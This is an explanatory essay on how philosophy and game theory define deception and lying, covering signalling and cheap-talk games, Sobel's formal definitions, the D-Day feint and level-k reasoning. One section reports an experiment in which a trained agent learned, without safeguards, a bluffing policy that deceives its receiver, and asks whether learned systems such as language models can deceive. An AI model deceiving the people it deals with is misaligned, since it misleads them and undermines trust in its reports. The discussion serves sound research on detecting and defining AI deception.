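# Definitions of deception in game theory and symbolic AI, and their fit to learning agents

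## What does it mean to deceive someone in a game?

To deceive someone is to lead them into a false belief on purpose. Philosophers have argued about the exact definition since antiquity, and more recently game theorists, logicians and computer scientists have written formal definitions. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and its definitions of deception concern what one player can lead another to think. In symbolic artificial intelligence, programmers write a machine's knowledge and goals as explicit statements, and deception is defined as a relation between statements about what one agent believes and what it wants another agent to believe.

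In both game theory and symbolic AI, the theorist specifies how the agents reason, or what they believe, before asking whether one of them deceives another. With most current AI systems, a training process adjusts the system's behaviour until it scores well, and nobody specifies what the system believes. How far the older definitions apply to such systems is an open question, and several researchers have written new ones for them.

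### The philosophical definition

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the philosopher James Edwin Mahon finds a dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", too broad, because a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as deceiving whoever looks at it. The usual fix is to require intent and add a condition on what the deceiver believes. In Thomas Carson's version, person x deceives person y if and only if x intentionally causes y to believe some proposition p, p is false, and x does not believe that p is true.

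The traditional version is slightly stricter because it requires x to know or believe that p is false. Suppose Michael has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge happens to be dangerous. This is deception on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one.

If y does not end up with a false belief, x has only tried to deceive y. A lie, however, does not have to be believed. On the traditional account, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today, knowing that she did, she has lied even if Nicole does not believe her. Unlike lying, deception does not require a statement, so players can deceive each other in games where they act instead of talking.

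Deception also does not require a falsehood. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. If John concludes, as Mary intends, that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived John without lying. Philosophers call such a statement a palter.

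It is harder to say whether concealing information counts as deception. Someone might hide a section of the newspaper so that another person never learns of a distant earthquake. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan classed keeping a person ignorant in this way as "negative" deception. Mahon notes a good reason not to count it as deception. Not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking that it is Riga, because only the second involves a false belief.

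People can also cause false beliefs by honest mistake. Suppose Steffi wrongly thinks that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul, who believes her. Some philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, allow for unintentional deception, but many others do not. Carson's definition excludes Steffi's mistake both because she did not intend to create a false belief and because she held the belief herself.

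Carson also considers a version of the definition that covers causing someone to persist in a false belief they would otherwise have had a chance to lose. Mahon's own proposal adds that the deceiver must work through evidence. Under this condition, writing a book that purports to prove vampires exist may deceive Ben, but operating on his brain until he believes in them does not.

### The war game

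Game theorists study such situations with signalling games between a sender and a receiver. The sender knows a fact that the receiver does not, called the state (or, by many authors, the sender's type). The sender acts or speaks first, and the receiver observes this signal and then acts. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the everyday example of a framed degree in a doctor's office. Patients cannot observe the doctor's skill, so they draw conclusions about it from the diploma.

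In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use a small signalling game, the war game, to test methods for keeping trained agents from deceiving. The sender learns whether it is strong (probability 0.9) or weak (probability 0.1), then defends or retreats. The receiver sees that move but not the sender's strength, and either attacks or holds back.

A strong sender prefers to defend and a weak one prefers to retreat. Taking the preferred action is worth 1 to the sender, and escaping attack is worth 2 whatever its strength. The receiver gets 1 for attacking a weak sender or sparing a strong one, and otherwise nothing. That leaves eight possible outcomes:

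| State | Sender's move | Receiver's move | Sender gets | Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | defend | hold back | 3 | 1 |
| strong | defend | attack | 1 | 0 |
| strong | retreat | hold back | 2 | 1 |
| strong | retreat | attack | 0 | 0 |
| weak | defend | hold back | 2 | 0 |
| weak | defend | attack | 0 | 1 |
| weak | retreat | hold back | 3 | 0 |
| weak | retreat | attack | 1 | 1 |

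This game has the same structure as the beer-quiche game, a standard textbook example that In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in 1987. In their story, one player sees what the other has for breakfast before deciding whether to challenge her to a duel. Bearman (2023), in *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, analyzes a version with the same probabilities and payoffs as our example, so his results apply here if we replace beer with defending and quiche with retreating.

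A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each thing it may observe. The sender's two most important policies here are to defend always and to defend only when strong, retreating when weak. Sahbane and colleagues call the second the honest policy.

Now suppose that the receiver attacks whoever retreats and spares whoever defends. Against this receiver, a strong sender does best to defend, for a payoff of 3. A weak sender gets 1 if it retreats, because it takes its preferred action and suffers an attack, and 2 if it defends, because it gives up the preferred action and escapes. Averaged over the two states:

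- always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9;
- the honest policy earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

The difference is small only because the sender is rarely weak. When it is, defending doubles its payoff. The receiver gets 1 in every round against an honest sender, but 0.9 on average against one that always defends.

### Why the receiver puts up with it

It might seem that the receiver should stop trusting defenders. Whether it should depends on what it ought to believe after seeing one. Before any signal, the receiver holds a prior, here a probability of 0.9 that the sender is strong. After the signal it holds a posterior, which follows from the prior and the sender's policy by Bayes' rule. Write s for the probability that a strong sender defends and w for the probability that a weak one does. Then

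P(strong | defend) = 0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1w).

Under the honest policy, s is 1 and w is 0, so the posterior is 1 and a sender who defends is certainly strong. If the sender always defends, s and w are both 1 and the posterior is 0.9, the same as the prior, so the receiver learns nothing from the signal.

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs and what the other player does. For this receiver, the expected payoff of attacking is the probability that the sender is weak, and the expected payoff of holding back is the probability that the sender is strong. It should therefore attack only when the sender is at least as likely to be weak as strong. With a posterior of 0.9 for strength, holding back has an expected payoff of 0.9 and attacking has 0.1, so the receiver will spare every defender even if it knows that weak senders defend too. If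 more than half of all senders were weak, always defending would stop working, because the receiver would attack defenders as well.

An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own. The honest policy is not part of an equilibrium, because the receiver's best response is to attack those who retreat, and a weak sender then gains by defending. If the sender always defends and the receiver attacks only those who retreat, their policies form an equilibrium. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because senders in both states send the same signal. In a separating equilibrium, senders in different states send different signals, so the receiver can infer the state.

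Separation typically needs a signal that is worth sending for one kind of sender but lowers the other's payoff too much. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, which Sobel takes as the canonical example, education is such a signal because able workers acquire it more easily. In the war game, a weak sender loses 1 by defending but gains 2 by escaping attack. If the preferred action were worth more than 2, a weak sender would retreat and accept the attack, and honesty would be an equilibrium.

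One piece of this equilibrium rests on weaker ground. If every sender defends, retreating is an off-path signal, which Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, defines as a message that no type of sender ever sends under the policies in use. Bayes' rule then comes out as zero divided by zero, and gives no posterior. Yet the receiver's readiness to attack a retreating sender is exactly what keeps weak senders defending. (It need not be a certainty. Attacking at least half the time is enough.)

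The standard remedy is to let the theorist choose the missing belief. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* that the receiver's reaction to an off-path signal only has to be a best response to *some* belief, and that this loose condition is why signalling games often have many equilibria. The war game has a second equilibrium, in which every sender retreats and the receiver would attack anyone who defended. The sender's average payoff there is only 2.1, and the equilibrium holds only if the receiver would believe that a defender was probably weak.

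Cho and Kreps proposed a test, the intuitive criterion, that rejects this second equilibrium. A weak sender already gets 3 by retreating unharmed and could get at most 2 by defending. Only a strong sender could gain by defending, so the receiver should take a defender to be strong and spare it. Strong senders would then start to defend. The same reasoning supports the first equilibrium. When everyone defends, only a weak sender could gain by retreating, so it makes sense for the receiver to attack any sender that retreats.

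Not everyone accepts beliefs of this sort. Kreps himself concedes, in a passage Zeng quotes, that what counts as intuitive is "largely subjective". Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects more fundamentally that theorists commonly see an equilibrium as a self-enforcing convention, but a belief about a situation that never arises is neither self-enforcing nor a convention. Wolitzky points to models that avoid the problem by letting senders try every signal while they learn, so that learning determines what each signal means.

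### A sender that learned its policy

So far the sender has chosen by calculation, comparing 2.9 with 2.8 and picking the larger. A learning agent gets its policy from training or experience rather than having it derived from a list of its beliefs and goals. Sahbane and colleagues held the receiver's policy fixed and trained the sender with a minimal form of reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward and moves towards whatever earned more. Without any safeguard, the sender learned to always defend.

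This can happen without the sender thinking about the receiver at all. During training, a weak sender gets a reward of 1 when it retreats and 2 when it defends. A simple learning rule therefore raises the probability of defending when weak until the sender nearly always does so. The finished policy consists of two probabilities, one for defending when strong and one for defending when weak.

The learning rule needs only the action and the reward, so nobody had to specify what this sender believes about the receiver. The rule works equally well whether attacks come from a reasoning opponent or from a coin toss whose odds depend on whether the sender retreats. A large language model is far more complicated but similar in this respect. Training sets billions of numerical weights, none of them labelled "the user believes that p". Something in those weights may well work like a belief, but a researcher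 would have to find it and argue for that reading, whereas a logician writes the agent's beliefs into the model at the outset.

### Is it deception?

In one round in ten, the sender is weak, defends and escapes attack. This looks like a bluff. The receiver acts as it would if it knew the sender was strong, and loses 1 by doing so. The sender gives up its preferred action, and its only gain is that the receiver doesn't attack. If the receiver never attacked, the sender would do better to retreat when weak, for an average of 3.

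Nobody in this game has lied, because defending is an action with no conventional meaning. A player may still have deceived another, since lying and deception can each occur without the other. Sobel (2019) draws this distinction for games in *Lying and Deception in Games*, much as Mahon does for ordinary life.

It is harder to identify the false belief. The receiver assigns a probability of 0.9 to facing a strong sender, and 90% of the senders it meets are strong. It has made no error of reasoning, and may even know the sender's full policy. Carson's definition treats belief as something a person either has or lacks, and gives no rule for deciding whether a probability of 0.9 counts as belief. If it does, the receiver believes something false when the sender turns out to be weak; otherwise, it only made a reasonable bet and lost.

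It is also unclear what the signal caused. The receiver's belief stays at 0.9 after the sender defends, which makes the move look closer to hiding the newspaper than to telling a falsehood. But a retreat would have provoked an attack, as if the receiver had learned that the sender was weak. Compared with retreating, defending preserved a belief that the receiver would otherwise have dropped, and the amendment about persisting in a false belief was made for such cases.

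Philosophers who put "intentionally" into the definition of deception had people in mind, and the word is hard to apply to the trained sender. We can say that a calculating player defends when weak because it expects the receiver to think it is strong, or not to find out that it is weak. The trained sender has only two probabilities and a history of rewards, so it is harder to credit with such a reason.

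## Can a player who reasons correctly be deceived?

The receiver in the war game reasons correctly and still spares a weak sender in one round out of ten. Game theorists would disagree about whether the sender has deceived it. Their disagreement is easiest to follow in games where the sender only talks, because talk can change the receiver's actions only by changing its beliefs.

### Why vague claims can be credible

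Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows the state θ, a number between 0 and 1, and sends a message, after which the receiver picks an action a. Think of a project manager who knows what share of a fund the project needs, and a head office that decides what share to grant. The office wants to grant exactly θ. The manager wants θ + b, where b is a fixed bias. In the usual example all values of θ are equally likely, and each player loses the square of the distance between the grant and what it wanted:

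- receiver's payoff: −(a − θ)²
- sender's payoff: −(a − θ − b)²

Exact, honest reports cannot be part of an equilibrium here. If the office believed every figure, a manager who needed 0.5 would ask for 0.5 + b, and the office would then have reason to stop believing the figures. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) gives a version with only four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. A sender in state 0 wants the action 3/16. If the receiver believes its report, claiming 1/4 leads to an action 1/16 away from that, while telling the truth leads to one 3/16 away.

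Coarser claims can still be credible in equilibrium. Let b be 0.1, and suppose the manager says only whether the need is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above it). The office's best response is to grant the average need in each group, 0.15 or 0.65. A manager who needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, and so is indifferent between the messages. Managers who need less prefer 0.15, and managers who need more prefer 0.65. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. It works because the manager can now exaggerate only by a large amount.

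Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form: the sender reveals only which of a limited number of intervals contains the state. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired. The groups are intervals because whenever one manager prefers the larger of two grants, so does every manager who needs more. In the example, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it, which limits how many fit. When b is 0.1, only two fit, because three would add up to more than 1. Five fit when b is 0.02, but only one fits when b is 0.25 or more, in which case the sender reveals nothing.

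Every cheap-talk game, whatever the bias, has an equilibrium in which the sender reveals nothing, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. If the office ignores all messages, the manager has no reason to prefer one to another and may as well send the same one every time. If the manager does that, the office is right to ignore the messages. Neither player benefits from babbling. With b at 0.1, the office's average loss is about 0.083 under babbling and 0.031 with two intervals, and the manager's loss falls by the same amount.

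In some games, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. Sobel (2007) notes in *Cheap Talk* that messages can be informative only if senders in different states want the receiver to take different actions. All job applicants want to look able, so an employer learns nothing from a bare claim of ability.

### Sobel's definitions

In this model, the words "low" and "high" have no meaning beyond how the players use them. If the manager swapped them and the office swapped its responses, every state would lead to the same grant as before. To define lies, *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) therefore gives messages accepted meanings. For every set of states Θ₀, there is a message that both players understand to mean "the state is in Θ₀". The sender may still use that message in some other way, and the receiver need not believe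 it.

A message is a **lie** in state θ if it means "the state is in Θ₀" and θ is not in Θ₀. If θ is in Θ₀, the message is true, and if θ is the only state in Θ₀, it is the whole truth. A signal with no accepted meaning, such as a large bet in poker, is neither true nor a lie. Unlike the traditional philosophical account, Sobel's definition does not require the speaker to intend to be believed.

Whether a message deceives depends on the receiver's beliefs. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's whole posterior after message m, and μ(θ | m) for the probability it gives to one state θ. The message m is **deceptive** in state θ if the sender had another message n available, with μ(θ | n) > 0, such that

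μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

for some number p that is at least 0 and less than 1, and some probability distribution ρ with ρ(θ) = 0.

The left side is the receiver's belief after the message it got, m. On the right side, μ(· | n) is the belief it would have held after the alternative message n, ρ is a belief that rules out the true state θ, and p is the weight on μ(· | n). So m deceives if it produces a mixture of the belief that n would have produced and a belief that rules out the truth. Since ρ gives θ zero probability, μ(θ | m) is only p times μ(θ | n). Requiring μ(θ | n) to be positive excludes cases where no message could have persuaded the receiver that the true state was possible.

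A message m is **strongly deceptive** if some alternative n would have produced a different belief that lies directly between the receiver's present one and the truth:

μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I(· | θ)

Here I(· | θ) is certainty that the state is θ, and p again is at least 0 and less than 1. With two states, any deceptive message is also strongly deceptive. With three or more, the definitions separate. Suppose that the true state is "low" and that the sender can choose between n and just one other message, which is m₁, m₂ or m₃:

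| Message | Low (true) | Middle | High | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | the alternative |
| m₁ | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | strongly deceptive |
| m₂ | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | deceptive, not strongly |
| m₃ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 | not deceptive |

All three messages halve the probability of the true state. After m₁, as after n, the receiver still thinks "middle" is four times as likely as "high", so n differs from m₁ only in leaving the receiver nearer the truth. m₂ changes those odds, but the true state still loses a larger share of its probability than any other state. After m₃ the true state no longer has the largest loss, because "middle" loses three quarters of its probability.

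One reason not to count m₃ as deceptive is that some receivers do better after it than after n. Suppose a receiver wins 10 for correctly guessing "low", 15 for "middle" and 1 for "high". After n it would guess "middle", with an expected prize of 6 against 5 for "low", and win nothing because the true state is "low". After m₃ it guesses "low" and wins 10. Sobel proves that this cannot happen with a deceptive message, because the alternative n would have been at least as good for any receiver who gains only by naming the exact state, whatever the prizes.

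The remaining terms concern payoffs. Let x be anything else the sender does that the receiver does not observe, and y(m) the receiver's response to m. A message is **damaging** in state θ if another one would have led the receiver to a response that was better for it:

Uᴿ(θ, x, y(m)) < Uᴿ(θ, x, y(n))

A **charade** is behaviour that the sender would have dropped if the receiver had known the state. Let yᴿ(θ, m, x) be the response of a receiver who knows θ. Then (m, x) is a charade if some other message n and action z would have served the sender better against that receiver:

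Uˢ(θ, m, x, yᴿ(θ, m, x)) < Uˢ(θ, n, z, yᴿ(θ, n, z))

A **bluff** is a charade that is also deceptive. A poker player who bets heavily on a poor hand is bluffing in this sense, because she would lose the bet if her opponents could see her cards.

### A deception in equilibrium

Sobel illustrates deception with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A and B. The sender always sends B in state 1 and sends A or B with equal probability in state 0.

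Over 400 rounds, state 1 produces about 200 B's, and state 0 produces about 100 A's and 100 B's. A receiver that hears A can be certain of state 0. After hearing B, it should give state 0 a probability of 100/300, or 1/3.

Now suppose that the state is 0 and the sender says B. If the sender had said A instead, the receiver would have given the true state a probability of 1. The formula holds with p = 1/3 and with ρ as certainty of state 1, so B is deceptive. In state 1, B is not deceptive, even though the receiver still gives state 0 a probability of 1/3, because A would have led the receiver to rule out the true state.

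An auditing game that Sobel takes from Kristóf Madarász shows why a sender might behave like this. Suppose, for example, that a firm earns 1 by reporting a good year (message B) and pays a fine of 2 if an audit reveals a bad year (state 0). If the receiver audits half of the good reports, a firm with a bad year averages zero whichever report it files, so it loses nothing by mixing them. The receiver wants its estimate to be close to the true state. Without an audit, its best estimate after B is 2/3, with an expected squared error of 2/9, so it should audit whenever that costs less than 2/9. If audit costs vary and fall below this level half the time, neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

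The receiver in this equilibrium correctly believes that one good report in three comes from a firm with a bad year. A false report still leaves its belief further from the truth than an honest one would have. The receiver could ignore all reports, but it would then lose the information they contain.

### Lies that fool nobody and truths that mislead

Deception depends on what the receiver infers, so changing the accepted meanings of messages need not change which messages deceive. Suppose that by convention A means "the state is 1" and B means "the state is 0", while everyone behaves as before. In state 0, the receiver still becomes certain of the true state after seeing A, although A is now a lie, and is still deceived by B, although B is now true.

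Less artificial cases are common. If every referee raises a candidate's grade by one and every reader takes one off again, every letter contains a lie and no reader is deceived. Nobody is deceived in any separating equilibrium, because the receiver always works out the state. If one referee gave an accurate grade instead, readers would lower it and underrate the candidate. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) makes the same point about any literally true message to a receiver who expects exaggeration. Sobel also describes his earlier model in which a hostile sender tells the truth for a while. The receiver comes to think that the sender is on its side, and the sender can exploit this later.

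A receiver who ignores all messages cannot be deceived. Its belief is the same after every message, so no other message would have brought that belief closer to the truth. Babbling therefore involves no deception, even if the statements are false.

If the number of messages is finite, the sender can also always avoid deceiving by sending whichever message gives the true state the highest probability. That message cannot be deceptive, because a deceptive message gives the true state a lower probability than some other message does.

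A message can be damaging without being deceptive. In the budget example, a manager who needs 0.35 says "high" and gets 0.65. The message is damaging because a grant of 0.15 would have been off by only 0.2 instead of 0.3. It is still not deceptive, since "high" was the only message in use after which the office would consider a need of 0.35 possible. The office is damaged in this way whenever the need is between 0.3 and 0.4, yet it prefers this equilibrium to babbling.

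Strong deception is more closely linked to harm. Sobel proves that a strongly deceptive message damages any receiver who responds optimally, whatever the receiver's preferences, as long as the alternative message would have changed the response. If the two players have the same payoffs, though, a sender's equilibrium message never damages the receiver, because that would also hurt the sender.

A charade need not deceive anyone. In Spence's job market, able workers may study longer than they would if employers already knew their ability, but the employers end up with correct beliefs. Cheap-talk games allow deception but not charades, because a receiver who knew the state would act the same way whatever the sender said. So nobody can bluff in these games, in Sobel's sense, however much the sender gains from a false belief.

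### Other standards

Some researchers deny that deception can occur in equilibrium. Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them. They count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior and with the policies in use, and they call such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". Under this definition, deception requires a receiver who is credulous or otherwise mistaken about the sender.

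This view has some merit, because a person who has been deceived has usually got something wrong, and the receiver who gives state 0 a probability of 1/3 after B has not. But poker is a problem for it. A good player may know exactly how often an opponent bluffs, fold to a bluff anyway, and be right to fold. Most people would still say that the bluff deceived her. Kartik and his colleagues judge her rule for reading bets, which is sound, whereas Sobel judges the belief it produces in this particular hand. Sobel's usage is closer to ordinary speech about bluffing, but under it "she was deceived" no longer implies that she should have believed something else.

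A message could also be said to deceive if it leaves the receiver's belief less accurate than it was before, which makes the prior the baseline. In the two-state example this gives the same result as Sobel's definition, since B lowers the probability of state 0 from 1/2 to 1/3. Sobel objects that a message could then count as deceptive without having any influence, and that the sender might be unable to avoid deceiving. Suppose a stubborn receiver gives the true state a probability of 0.3 whatever it hears, when the correct prior is 0.5. Every message would then count as deceptive. This cannot happen with a receiver who applies Bayes' rule to the sender's actual policy, because its posteriors average out to the prior and so cannot all be lower.

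The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, set out a legal test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. As the FTC (2016) restates it, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do.

Sobel regards the first part of the FTC's test as consistent with his definition. The reference to reasonable consumers can fit too, but it leaves open who counts as reasonable. An inflated advertisement misleads a consumer who takes it literally but doesn't harm one who discounts it. The standards differ on materiality. A false claim that changes a buyer's beliefs but not her purchase can be deceptive under Sobel's definition, but the FTC would not pursue it. Sobel treats the FTC's full test as closer to his notion of damage, which makes sense for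 an agency whose job is to prevent harm.

Bertomeu and Cheynel build on Sobel's distinction between lying and deception, but they measure deception by the gap between what the receiver expects after a report and what the sender expects, rather than by a comparison with other messages. This makes deception a matter of degree and easy to attach a penalty to. Under their measure, a sender can be deceptive towards a receiver who ignores every report, which Sobel's definition rules out.

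With this measure they find that penalties for lying and for deception have opposite effects. In their model the official language is imperfect, just as a worker's grades and degrees are an imperfect record of ability. Higher penalties for departing from the literal truth reduce exaggeration, but they also make the sender pass on more of the record's errors, so the receiver learns less. Higher penalties for misleading people make the sender correct for those errors. The sender's reports then contain more exaggeration, but the receiver can predict it and subtract it.

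### Is leaving something out deceptive?

Under Sobel's definition, a sender who tells only part of the truth is deceptive if they could have revealed all of it. This is his most disputable verdict, and its clearest cases are in disclosure games, where a sender can withhold facts but cannot invent them.

Suppose that a quarter of sellers have tested their product and seen it pass, a quarter have seen it fail, and half have never tested it. Sellers can show a test result but cannot fake one. Those whose product passed show the result, and the rest stay silent. A buyer who sees no result should assign a probability of 1/3 to a failed test. A seller whose product failed is deceptive in staying silent, because showing the result would have raised that probability to 1. Yet its silence still moves the buyer towards the truth, from a prior of 1/4 to 1/3, so the seller would not count as deceptive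 if the prior were the baseline.

Sobel's verdict seems the better one here, and the FTC's inclusion of omissions points the same way. The seller is hiding among people who have nothing to show. (If buyers knew that every seller had run the test, this would not work, because they would read silence as failure.)

The same reasoning is much less convincing for a job market in which nobody gets a degree. Suppose a degree would prove that a worker is highly able, but would cost her more than she would gain in wages. Since nobody has a degree, employers treat everyone as average. The able worker could have convinced them otherwise and did not, so Sobel counts her as deceiving them. Few people would call it deception when a worker merely declines to pay for proof of her ability.

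The seller profits from the buyer's ignorance, while the worker loses by her employer's ignorance and saves only the cost of the degree. Sobel's other terms do not capture this difference. Neither is bluffing, because neither would gain by behaving differently towards someone who already knew the facts. Both may be doing damage, since the buyer and the employer could have made better decisions if they had known the missing fact. A philosopher who requires an intention to mislead could easily separate the two cases.

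Still, the objection applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. The manager who says "high" is also vague, but does not deceive, because the office would not have believed an exact figure. A vague speaker counts as deceptive only if a more precise message would have been believed. Sobel worries that his basic definition permits "too much" deception, and he offers strong deception as a stricter alternative. That helps when there are many states, but not in the examples of the seller and the worker, whose messages are both strongly deceptive because the proof they withheld would have established the truth.

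### What the definitions take for granted

Sobel's basic model assumes a good deal about the players:

- **The sender knows the state**, and the possible states form a fixed, finite list. If the sender has only partial information, accepted meanings have to refer to what it observed. Sobel is unsure about probabilities. He would like to call a forecaster a liar for announcing a 5% chance of rain when expert information puts it at 95%, but an observer might never be able to establish the lie.
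- **The available messages are fixed.** Add a more informative message that the receiver would believe, and an innocent statement can become deceptive.
- **The receiver has a posterior after every message**, including those that nobody sends.
- **The sender knows these posteriors.** If it is wrong about them, it may try to deceive and fail, or mislead the receiver without meaning to.
- **Messages have accepted meanings.** Only the definition of lying needs this. The requirement is a substantial one, though, and Andreas Blume's *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) presents a shared language as necessary for effective communication.
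- **The receiver's payoff does not depend directly on the message.** The definition of damage needs this, so that any harm comes through the receiver's response.

Whether the office is deceived can depend entirely on the condition about unsent messages. Suppose that every manager says "hello" and the office grants 0.5. If the office would learn nothing from any other word either, nobody is deceiving it. If it would take "goodbye" to mean that the need is exactly 0.5, then a manager who needs 0.5 deceives it by saying "hello". The managers' behavior and the grant are the same in both cases. The verdict in the war game can also depend on a retreat that never happens, since everyone defends.

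The list does not include intention. Sobel informally describes deception as deliberate, but his formula refers only to what the receiver believes after each message. Deception is deliberate only in that the sender is assumed to know what those beliefs will be. A sender that chose B for no reason would still satisfy the formula, which matters for a sender that got its policy from training.

The formula also applies outside equilibrium, to any posteriors the receiver may have, including those it formed by misunderstanding how the sender behaves.

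## How is deception defined when a player misunderstands the opponent or the game?

Sobel's formula takes the receiver's beliefs as given, so it does not explain how a receiver comes to misunderstand a sender. Other game theorists have modelled the misunderstanding itself. Successful deception between enemies is hard to explain without such a misunderstanding.

### The fake army

Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans massed their defences there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, finds it puzzling that the Germans let an enemy fool them with a message that was easy to fake. Crawford is also puzzled that the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't feint at Normandy and land at Calais, the more valuable target.

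Crawford reduces the history, which he admits was much more complex, to a zero-sum game, in which one side loses whatever the other gains. The Allies attack one place and the Germans defend one. This table gives the Allies' gain, with 1.4 as an example of what an undefended Calais might be worth:

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
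| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Without messages, each side has to be unpredictable. In the only equilibrium, the Allies attack Normandy 58% of the time, the Germans defend Calais 58% of the time, and the Allies gain 0.58 on average. (If an undefended Calais is worth a, all three numbers are a/(1 + a).)

Letting the Allies announce a target first does not change the outcome. If the announcement carried information, the Germans could use it to cut their losses, so the Allies would do better to say something uninformative. Every equilibrium is therefore a "babbling" one, in which the Germans ignore the announcement, and building a fake army would not help the Allies.

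### Senders who exploit the credulous

In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) answers both puzzles by letting some players follow fixed rules. Receivers called Believers defend whichever place the sender names, while Inverters assume the sender is lying and defend the other place. Senders called Truthtellers name Calais and Liars name Normandy, but both attack Calais. The remaining players, whom Crawford calls sophisticated, know how common each rule is and respond optimally to the mixture, although they cannot tell which kind of player they are facing.

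Suppose that 45% of receivers are Believers, 15% are Inverters and 40% are sophisticated, and that the sophisticated ones always defend Calais. A sophisticated sender then has four options:

- announce Calais and attack Normandy, which works against Believers and sophisticated receivers: 0.85 × 1 = 0.85;
- announce Normandy and attack Calais, which works only against Believers: 0.45 × 1.4 = 0.63;
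- announce Normandy and attack it, which works against Inverters and sophisticated receivers: 0.55 × 1 = 0.55;
- announce Calais and attack it, which works only against Inverters: 0.15 × 1.4 = 0.21.

The best of these is what the Allies did. It wins the smaller prize, but wins it more often.

To see why a sophisticated receiver would defend Calais, suppose that 60% of senders are Liars, 20% are Truthtellers and 20% are sophisticated. An announcement of Normandy then comes from a Liar, who will attack Calais, so the receiver does better defending Calais. An announcement of Calais is equally likely to come from a Truthteller, who will attack there, or from a sophisticated sender, who will attack Normandy. In that case the receiver loses 0.5 on average if it defends Calais and 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 if it defends Normandy, so Calais is again the better choice.

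So a sophisticated receiver defends the wrong place against a sophisticated sender, but Crawford does not count it as fooled because it knows there is an even chance of this. It is also not deceived under Sobel's definition if we treat the landing place as the state, because announcing Normandy would have made it rule out a Normandy landing. In this model, only the Believers and Inverters, who interpret messages by rules that don't depend on what senders actually do, form a false belief that a sophisticated sender can exploit.

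These results depend on the mix of players. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001), an early presentation of the model, works out the limits for a case with three Believers to every Inverter and three Liars to every Truthteller. Feinting at Calais is an equilibrium as long as fewer than 58% of receivers are Believers and fewer than 26% of senders are sophisticated. With more Believers, sophisticated senders should feint at Normandy and attack Calais. With more sophisticated senders, their feint becomes too predictable and they have to randomize. If sophisticated players are common in both roles, everyone's average payoff is the same as in the game without messages.

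The fixed rules come from step-by-step reasoning, which behavioural economists call level-k thinking. It starts with a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes the message. The next sender lies because it expects to be believed, and the next receiver inverts the message because it expects a lie. The sender after that tells the truth because it expects the receiver to invert the message. Crawford finds this last step in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, where the defeated general Cao Cao must flee by an easy road or an awful one. His pursuer Kongming waits on the awful road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a trick, chooses that road and is caught.

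There is some evidence that people reason like this. In an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer that Crawford discusses, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then had to guess the true one. The sender earned most if the guess was too high by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the treatment. With a gap of 2, the only equilibria are babbling ones, yet higher true numbers still led to higher reports. Senders exaggerated but were more truthful than in any equilibrium, and receivers believed them more than they should have. This makes sense if people start from the literal meaning of a message and adjust it once or twice for the other side's motives.

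### Inferences that are right only on average

Crawford's Believers and Inverters do not draw inferences from how senders behave. In *Towards a theory of deception* (2005), David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel wanted to explain how someone who does draw inferences from accurate information could still be deceived. They define deception as the process of choosing actions "to induce erroneous inferences so as to take advantage of them".

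The opening example is a fairy tale in which a mother goat teaches her kids to recognize the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. These tests work until the kids tell the wolf what they are looking for, and he softens his voice and whitens his feet with flour. The kids go on trusting the tests as if they had not told him.

Their main example concerns the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose that half of all people are manipulative. People who are not manipulative slightly enjoy making eye contact, so they always do it. Manipulative people find it a slight effort, so they do it only when they have something to gain. This happens in the 20% of encounters where the other person decides whether to do them a favour. She will do it only if she thinks there is at least a 70% chance that they are not manipulative.

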